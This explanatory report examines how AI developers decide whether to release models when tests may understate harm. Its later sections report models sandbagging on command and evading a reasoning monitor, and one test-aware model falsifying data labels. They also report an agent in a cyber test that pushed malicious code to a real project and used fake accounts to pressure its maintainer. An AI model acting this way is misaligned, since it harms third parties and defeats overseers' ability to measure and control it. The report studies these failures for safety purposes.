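# Deciding whether to release an AI model when tests may understate the harm it will do

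## What a release decision is and what test results contribute to it

A release decision is a developer's choice whether to release an AI model fully, release it only to some users or with only some functions, delay it, or cancel it. Before choosing, large developers run evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. A safeguard is anything that reduces harm from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting access, or monitoring. Most evaluations take place before release, while any harm would mostly occur afterward, so developers have to infer from the tests how the model will behave with new users, and they can get this wrong.

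OpenAI has made several kinds of release decision. In April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. In 2026 it restricted a model built for very long tasks to limited internal use. In September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and that releasing it required stronger safeguards. It has also halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns, which prompted the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Updates count as releases too. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a developer can face a release decision every two or three months for a single product.

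### Who decides, and when

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the safety evidence and recommends the safeguards a model needs. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can approve deployment, ask for more tests, or ask for stronger protections. The company's leadership accepts or rejects this advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

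Other companies have different rules for release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers and found some accountability arrangement in all twelve and conditions for halting a deployment in nine. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, describes how the chipmaker Nvidia assigns approval by risk score. A business unit leader signs off on models at the fourth of five risk levels, and an independent committee signs off on those at the fifth. For the most part, the company that built a model also judges whether its risks are acceptable, and the report points out that no established mechanism exists for validating that judgement before release.

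Developers decide more than once whether to release a model. They first train it on huge amounts of text and other data, then alternate between further training and tests until the results meet their specification. They combine it with other software into a product, release the product, and continue to monitor and update it. In its November 2026 account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI distinguishes between research, where the model stays in a closed test environment, internal deployment, where the company's own staff use it, and external deployment. Each move to wider use needs its own decision. The developer's staff may have worked with the model for weeks before the public gets it, and what happened in those weeks is also evidence.

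### The evidence on the table

Capability tests measure what a model could help someone do, or do on its own. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts the common methods by how directly they measure the danger. The least demanding method is comparison. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than an older one that the developer considered safe to release, the developer can infer that its biological risk is no higher. If comparison is inconclusive, testers look at bottlenecks, the obstacles that experts think keep most people from causing severe harm. For example, if a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making a biological weapon, testers measure whether the model lets them carry out laboratory procedures. The most demanding method simulates a large part of the threat. Novices attempt a stand-in for the core steps,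 with and without the model, and testers measure how much more often they succeed with it. In practice, developers mix these methods or run them side by side. The results show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or stops a release.

Behaviour tests cover what the model tends to do, including when nobody is trying to misuse it. For example, they check whether it flatters users, invents facts, or takes actions its user never approved. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists fixed tests for known problems, monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial auditing, a form of stress test. It also lists deployment simulation, in which a new model responds to real past conversations so that the developer can predict its behaviour after release.

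Safeguard tests check whether the protections can be defeated. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simple rewordings of harmful requests got past a model's safety training. OpenAI reports a more encouraging result in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). After the long-task model misbehaved in internal use, the company built new safeguards and replayed some of the situations where it had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. But the set of situations was small, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behavior in the replay, so this is modest evidence of how well the safeguards will work elsewhere.

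Red-teaming means asking people, often experts in the relevant field, to provoke failures on purpose. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt to the model and follow up on whatever looks weak. The outcome depends heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many attempts they get and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk may still be high when a red team finds nothing, particularly if the team had little time or access.

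Finally, a developer can test the new version with real users. In an A/B test, the developer gives it to a small share of users and compares it with the current version on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This is the only pre-launch evidence in this list that comes from ordinary use, but it is poor at detecting harms that users enjoy.

These results do not all carry the same weight in the decision. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's safety evaluations could block a launch but dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company had used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block launches. A bad score on a test like that changes little unless someone has agreed beforehand that it can hold up the release.

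### Why a test result is an estimate

Testers run the model on a sample of prompts, use some rule to count the answers that show a given behavior, and infer from that count how often the behavior would occur elsewhere. The count would change with different prompts, and it can change even with the same prompts because models generate their answers partly at random.

The error that matters most here has a simple measure, the underestimation ratio:

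underestimation ratio = true rate of harm in use ÷ rate the tests predicted

Suppose tests predict 2 incidents per million conversations, but 20 per million occur after release. The ratio of actual to predicted incidents is 20 ÷ 2 = 10. A ratio of 1 means the prediction was correct, and a ratio below 1 means the model did less harm than predicted. The total harm also depends on the number of conversations. With 50 million conversations a week, the developer expected 100 incidents a week and gets 1,000.

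Nobody can know the ratio on the day of the decision, because its numerator, the rate of harm in actual use, can be measured only once people use the model, and only if someone counts the incidents. The ratio also differs from one harm to another. The tests could predict the rate of insults accurately but give a rate for bad medical advice that is ten times too low. If the tests found no incidents, the predicted rate is zero and the ratio is undefined. The developer then has to work out how high the true rate could be for the tests still to find nothing.

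Much of the error in predicting harm from tests comes from outside the model. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, use the term "user entropy" for the many ways in which people phrase requests, read the answers, and use a tool for purposes its maker had not considered. Standard tests remove this variation as noise. Schwartz and Waters compare such tests to clinical trials, which measure a drug under controlled conditions but are little help to a planner who needs to know how an infection will spread in a city's schools. They also object to scores reported without context. A manager told that a model has an 11% rate of invented facts still needs to know 11% of what, for whom, and under which conditions. Their reasoning seems sound, but the paper offers more reasoning than measurement, and it argues for a programme of large user trials that they are setting up themselves.

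The harm a model can do also depends on the system around it and how long it works. ChatGPT joins several models to a chat interface, filters, web access and other applications. A model with tools and hours to work can do damage that it could not do by answering a single question. When OpenAI used the long-task model internally, it found failures that its existing tests had not captured, and it concluded that tests meant for shorter tasks can miss what a persistent model does. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, and later restored limited access.

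### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Models have also become more likely to recognise that they are being tested, which may change how they behave. In addition, nobody can write tests for every use that the public will find.

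Two studies in the report address how well benchmark scores predict a model's behavior in use. In one, researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment. The results also fit a narrower conclusion, because the researchers found the errors by looking for them, and a developer who chose the right test could have found them too. The second study is more direct evidence because it covers real use. Across more than 300,000 interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. The report gives no predicted rate of such responses for comparison,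 so it shows that there is a gap between benchmark scores and performance in use, but not how large it is.

Tests may also overstate the harm a model will do. Bengio and colleagues observe that benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real tasks are messier than test questions. The same could hold for harmful tasks, and a model that does well on a biology exam may be less help in a laboratory than its score suggests. Decision-makers should therefore not assume that every worrying result understates the harm. Tests are most likely to understate a harm when they don't cover it, when real use differs a lot from the test, or when the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

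### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can release a model that goes on to do far more harm than predicted. The GPT-4o update is a well-documented case. The update did well in OpenAI's behaviour tests and users in the A/B test liked it, so the company finished rolling it out on Friday, 25 April 2025. But the model was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. None of its pre-release tests had tracked sycophancy, so it had no predicted rate for that behaviour.

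A developer can also withhold a model that would have done little harm. People then go without the model's benefits in medicine, research or ordinary work, and the developer risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. This mistake is much harder to see because nobody learns what the withheld model would have done, whereas a bad release leads to complaints, incidents and sometimes a public post-mortem. The known cases are therefore mostly bad releases, and they are a poor guide to how often developers have been too careful. Over-caution can be seen on a small scale at OpenAI, which made the first safeguards for its long-task model deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to interrupt its staff less often.

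For a given body of evidence, a stricter release standard makes harmful releases rarer but needless delays more common. Governments face a similar choice between acting early, which risks ineffective or harmful rules, and waiting for proof, which leaves society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Better evidence reduces both mistakes, and releasing a model with additional safeguards makes either mistake less harmful. Several developers did this in 2025 when they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons.

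The harm from a mistaken release depends partly on whether the developer can undo it. OpenAI completed its rollback in about a day because it ran the model on its own service. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with the necessary hardware can use to run it, cannot take them back, so it needs stronger evidence before publishing.

### The order of the work

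A decision-maker who expects the tests to be imperfect can take the problem in this order:

1. Set the conditions for release before testing, with a safety margin, a gap left on purpose between the measured result and the level the developer considers unacceptable.
2. Check the results for reasons they may be too low.
3. Estimate the harms that are too rare to show up in tests.
4. Replay real past conversations with the new model.
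5. Weigh full release, delay and limited release against each other.
6. Put the argument in writing as a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and have outsiders check it.
7. Decide what to do where the evidence conflicts.
8. Widen access in stages, starting inside the company.
9. Monitor the released model, and withdraw it if needed.

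## Set the conditions for release before testing

If a developer sees the test results before deciding what would count as a bad one, it may well decide that none of them are bad. By then it has paid for the training, planned a launch date and watched the model do well on most tests. If one test out of thirty comes back poor, staff can usually find a fault in it: the prompts were unrealistic, the grading was too strict, or no real user would try that. Some of these objections will be right, which makes the wrong ones harder to spot. Medical researchers face the same temptation, so they register a trial's main outcome before they enrol patients. A developer can similarly set a release condition by writing down, before testing, which result would stop or restrict the release.

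A developer can fix too much in advance. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, named specific tests in its first safety policy in 2023 and stopped doing so a year later. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons: tests chosen beforehand may miss new risks or prove too cautious, and the company's best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. These are fair reasons not to fix the tests, but a developer can still fix the rest of the condition, which is the harm, the action and the person who decides. It can improve the tests in the meantime, provided that it makes any change before it sees the new model's score.

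### The parts of a condition

A usable condition has six parts. The rule on biological and chemical weapons in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last revised in April 2025, contains some version of each:

1. The harm. People with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat with the model's help.
2. The measurable sign. Testers check how useful the model's information is at each stage of making a weapon, and how well the model works with connected tools.
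3. The level that triggers action. The model gives "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI also sets scores in advance for its automated tests, but the framework does not list them.
4. The safety margin. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities.
5. The action. OpenAI tightens security while it develops the model, and adds safeguards against misuse before releasing it.
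6. The exception. The company's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

The third part is the weakest, since two competent testers could disagree about whether some help was "meaningful". The preset scores reduce this problem but don't remove it. A score above the preset level indicates that the model may have crossed the threshold, and the advisory group then weighs that score against everything else it knows. The group can also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. This flexibility is useful when a test turns out to be faulty, but it also allows the group to explain away a high score, which a condition is supposed to prevent.

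Exceptions need as much care as the level. Someone will eventually have a good reason to release a model that has failed a condition, such as a broken test. Whoever grants the exception should not be responsible for the launch date, and should give the reason in writing before the release. At OpenAI, the leadership is responsible for both safety and the launch.

### Working out the margin

Suppose that a developer considers a score of 60 on some test of dangerous ability unacceptable. It also expects that better prompts, better tools and further training could add up to 15 points to a model's score before the next round of tests. The developer should then act at

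60 − 15 = 45.

A model that scores 50 is below the limit when tested but could reach 65 after release, so the developer has to add safeguards or hold it back. A model that scores 44 could reach 59, so the developer may release it. If repeated runs of the test also differ by up to 4 points, the action level falls to 41.

Choosing the 15-point margin is the hard part. Testers can estimate it by retesting older models with newer methods and measuring how much the scores rise, but the next improvement may be larger than any so far. If the true gain is 25 points, the model that scored 44 ends up at 69. A wider margin protects against this but also restricts more models that would have been harmless.

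Anthropic's experience suggests that developers cannot yet estimate such margins well. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer between the current model and a capability threshold. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with gains in the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in a review of its first year under the policy that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold figure and asked for informal estimates of future gains, because it considered the science too immature to support a precise number.

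A perfect score on a test also leaves unclear how far the model's ability exceeds what the test requires. OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. A developer that expects its models to improve should have a harder test ready before the old one stops being informative.

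### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas of such harm and sets two levels in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help |
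| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | Outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

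When a model reaches High capability, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release, except in self-improvement, where it needs only stronger security. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what the Critical safeguards would be. If a model reached Critical, the company had to halt further development until it had specified them, but it expected to update the framework before then. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised this gap that year, objected that the framework gave no level of assurance for safeguards in general, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

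The gap mattered in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run, and announced that OpenAI would rework the framework to cover training as well as release. On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra did meet the Critical definition and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model on 3 September.

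The framework did slow OpenAI down, which was a real sacrifice and counts in the framework's favour, but it did not work as written. OpenAI halted parts of Astra's development and continued others under tighter controls. It announced the rewrite after the model had come within reach of the level, although it had planned to update the framework first. It also defined the missing safeguards, tested them and judged them adequate within 25 days, with a finished model waiting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training.

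A second event behind the rewrite was the kind of failure a margin guards against. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a safeguard switches on only once the developer believes a model is dangerous, an underestimate also keeps the safeguard off. OpenAI now monitors all training by trial and reward, and all evaluations with tools, for models at or above a set level of general ability. This trigger is cruder, but it depends less on a correct guess about any one danger.

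### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, was still current on Anthropic's policy page (2026) in early December. The policy has four thresholds. The first covers helping people with basic training make known types of chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers replacing the rare experts a well-funded team would need to create new types. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automating research, above all research on AI itself.

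The fourth threshold has the most exact definition. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means that two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year triples both computing power and efficiency, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times, and a year at double speed would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. The threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling. Including expected doublings provides a margin, because the company can act before the change shows up in its measurements.

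For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and record their reasoning in regular risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose.

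Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its third version from September 2025, has the clearest built-in margin of the three. It sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. For each level's early-warning tests, the company sets a lower "alert threshold" that a model should trip before it reaches the level itself and before the next round of tests. The alert threshold corresponds to the 45 in the example above, and its value depends on the same uncertain estimate of how far a model can improve between tests.

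### What the law requires

All three policies began as voluntary documents, but the law now requires some of what they contain. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet those duties. Signatories agree to define acceptable risk, allow for a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable by that definition. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they judge their safeguards before release, and must then follow what they publish. Under both the Code and SB 53, the developer chooses the acceptable level of risk and must be able to explain that choice.

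OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both sets of rules. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also adds two areas, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation of people. If the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not release the model until it has reduced that risk. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes down why, along with the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasoning. Any developer could usefully write down these conditions, so that the people who monitor the model after release know what to look for.

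The weak points are again in the levels. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" without saying how large they will be. It describes its levels for manipulation and most of those for loss of control as exploratory, and it expects to deal with manipulation mainly by monitoring after release. A regulator could check that OpenAI followed its procedure, but would struggle to show that the company had accepted too much risk.

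### When danger cannot be ruled out

Tests often end without a clear answer, so a release condition needs a default for inconclusive results. Several developers have chosen to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless they can show that it has not. An inconclusive result then leads to stronger safeguards.

Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it could not clearly rule this out, which it had done for every earlier model. It therefore released Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections, which are safeguards against weapons-related misuse and theft of the model. OpenAI says it also treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence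 that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

Astra is a rare case in which the rule can be checked, because OpenAI kept testing after applying it. OpenAI applied the rule on 7 August and had positive evidence by 1 September, including a chain of previously unknown flaws that the model used to break out of a hardened browser. A developer that waited for proof would have left its weaker controls in place for those weeks. However, one case is little evidence of how often the rule raises false alarms, which can also do harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

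The rule also distinguishes less between models as they improve. Once every new model does well on the available tests, developers cannot rule out danger for any of them. Anthropic came close to this point with automated research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but conceded that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whatever it decided about the threshold. When a threshold is hard to judge, it is sensible to tie the action to something easier to establish, as Anthropic did here.

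It also matters who judges whether a model's crossing a threshold can be ruled out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Under a strict "cannot rule out" rule, this kind of doubt from an informed outsider would be enough to trigger action. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, however, this threshold counts as met only when Anthropic determines that it is.

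### Thresholds that move

The most serious criticism of these policies is that their thresholds were vague to begin with, and that companies rewrote them as their models came close. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a good test of this criticism. The company added it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and replaced it in February 2026. In April it clarified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it specified that steady overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The July change took effect a week before the date of the models that METR later questioned.

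The reason Anthropic gave makes sense, though the timing looks bad. The threshold is supposed to catch the start of runaway improvement, and steady progress is not strong evidence of that. Anthropic also did not use the new wording to avoid the threshold for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing of 10 November, where it declared the threshold met based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This history looks more like honest difficulty with a hard definition than evasion. Even so, outsiders could not have used the threshold to predict what Anthropic would do.

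Version 3.0 made a larger change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations if others do not. Anthropic argues that overall risk depends on every developer. In its view, if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify which tests or safeguards future models will need, so it asks for a strong argument instead of a fixed list of controls. It says it remains free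 to pause and would strongly consider doing so.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments", but argued that the policy had never been as binding as it seemed. Anthropic could always revise it, and earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

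This defence is accurate, but anyone who makes it concedes much of the critics' case. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. Anthropic withdrew the promise while acknowledging that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Outsiders also lost a commitment they could check. They could see whether a company had paused, but whether it has made a "strong argument" is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. But if Anthropic would have broken the promise under pressure, it gave false comfort to governments that relied on it, and it is better for them to know this in advance. Which side is right depends on whether Anthropic would have paused, and nobody has evidence on that.

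A developer can revise its thresholds without inviting this suspicion if it judges each model by the conditions in force when testing began and applies any change from the next model onward. If a condition turns out to be so flawed that it must be changed sooner, the developer can publish the model's result under both the old and new wording, so that others can see whether the change altered the decision.

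## Check the results for reasons they may be too low

Before a developer compares test results with the release conditions it set in advance, it should check whether the results are too low. A measured ability or rate of harm can fall below the true value for six common reasons. Decision-makers can correct for some of these with simple arithmetic, but for others they can only find out whether the problem is present and, if it is, give the result less weight.

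### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full capabilities. If they use poor prompts, leave out tools or stop early, the model looks less capable than it is. Test results can also understate a model's capabilities by more after its release. Bengio and colleagues find that AI systems increasingly improve through techniques developers apply after initial training, such as refining a model for a specific task or letting it use more computing power for each answer. Outsiders can use some of these techniques too, so a model may become more dangerous even if its developer doesn't change it.

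A result may also be too low because the tester allowed too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, but someone who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the attempts are independent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) in which the attacker gets several attempts and the model passes only if it resists all of them.

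One of OpenAI's experiments with Astra shows how much a single instruction can change a result. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and had a second AI model read Astra's written reasoning for signs of this. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, the monitor still caught it about as often as when Astra hadn't been told. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. A tester who had only told Astra about the monitor would have concluded that the monitor worked.

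A score that was still rising when testing stopped is a clear sign of weak elicitation, and so is giving testers little time with the model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning on only two of them. The remedy is to give testers the tools, time and reasoning settings that a determined user would have, let them train the model further on the task, and keep testing until extra effort stops raising the score. The safety margin then has to cover only techniques that nobody has invented yet.

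### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars carried software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. Those tests misled regulators even though the cars had no intentions, and tests of an AI model could likewise mislead whether or not the model has real desires or understanding.

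Kovařík and colleagues work through a simple case. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests before releasing it. Before the tests, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be trustworthy or to sometimes write insecure code on purpose. If an untrustworthy assistant did this 1% of the time, in both tests and real use, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A clean result would therefore cut the odds that the assistant is untrustworthy from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But an assistant that can tell tests from real use could pass every test whether or not it is trustworthy. The odds would then stay even, and another 10,000 tests would not change them.

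Real models probably fall between these two cases. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests, does no harm in those, and otherwise behaves as it would in use. Then

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × true rate, so the underestimation ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − *a*).

The true rate is twice the measured rate if the model recognises half of its tests, and ten times the measured rate if it recognises 90% of them.

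Apollo found that Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. By the formula, 50.6% implies a ratio of about 2, which a developer could easily allow for. But a model can also recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers who examined the model's internal activity found signs of unspoken awareness in about 29% of transcripts from the main behaviour tests.

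Awareness of being tested has not risen with every new model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found less unprompted awareness in an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 than in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models could still tell tests from real use when asked, according to the work behind AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

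Even a very low rate of misbehaviour can be weak evidence if the model is highly aware that it is being tested. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. Apollo judged that, with so much awareness and so little time for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

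Sandbagging, when a model performs below its ability on a test, is mainly a problem for capability tests, because a low score can lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a dangerous-knowledge test, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol could lower its score too, but the monitor caught it nearly every time, even when OpenAI told it to avoid detection. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection on a software engineering test, the monitor that read its reasoning caught none of its deliberate failures. The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice caught 2.1% of those failures and almost none of the wrong answers on the knowledge test. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

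Astra did all this under instruction, so the experiment is evidence that the model can do it, but little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. The weakness also had little effect on OpenAI's own decision about cybersecurity, because Astra scored high and OpenAI already treated it as Critical. It would matter more for a model that had been given lighter safeguards because of its low scores. Sandbagging may also become harder to detect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

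Decision-makers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions tests, graders or rewards, and whether its scores are oddly low in dangerous subjects compared with harmless neighbouring ones or jump after a little further training. OpenAI suggests treating a test in which the model reasons about its grading much like a test whose answers it saw in training. That means giving the result less weight or building a more realistic test, with believable data and tool responses. Models are also less likely to recognise a test that replays real conversations than one that uses invented scenarios. If testers suspect sandbagging, they can train the model on correct answers to similar questions and test it again. A model that still scores low may be sandbagging in a way that the training did not remove.

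### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, AISI ran several models through cybersecurity challenges with a live internet connection. The models were supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Across 122 attempts, AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the real internet, according to its incident paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst of them, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

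AISI then recreated the situation in simulation to find out what had gone wrong and whether other models would do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

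Newer Claude models attacked less in these replays, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all. But Opus 5.5 also mentioned more often in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that mention this generally do not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether awareness of being tested or better training explains the newer models' behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

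Both explanations could be partly right, and researchers cannot distinguish them from attack rates alone. They can exclude runs in which a model voices suspicion, but a model may have suspicions it doesn't voice, and the remaining runs may be unusual in other ways. More realistic simulations would help, and AISI is working on them.

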